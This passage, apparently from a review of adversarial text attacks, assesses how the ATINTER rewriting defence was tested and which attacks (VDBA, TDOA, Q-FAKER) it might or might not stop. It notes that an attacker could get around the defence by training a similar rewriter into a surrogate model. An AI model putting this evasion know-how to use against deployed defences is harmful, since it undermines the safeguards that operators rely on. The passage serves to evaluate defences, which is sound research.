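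Gupta and colleagues set no limit on the attackers' queries in these tests because a lower limit makes any defence look better. They also count how many queries an attack needs against each defence, which implies that the attacks received the defended system's answers and could keep searching for edits that survived rewriting. This makes the test harder than those for TDOA and VDBA, in which the attacker never reacts to the defence. However, the five attacks are general methods that predate ATINTER, so they were not designed to exploit it. An attacker who knew how ATINTER worked could train a similar rewriter and include it in the surrogate.

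Neither the VDBA paper nor the TDOA paper tests its attack against ATINTER. ATINTER might well weaken both attacks, because they rely heavily on the kind of word replacement it learned to reverse. It is less likely to work against Q-FAKER, which discards the second half of a text, so a rewriter has nothing to restore that half from.
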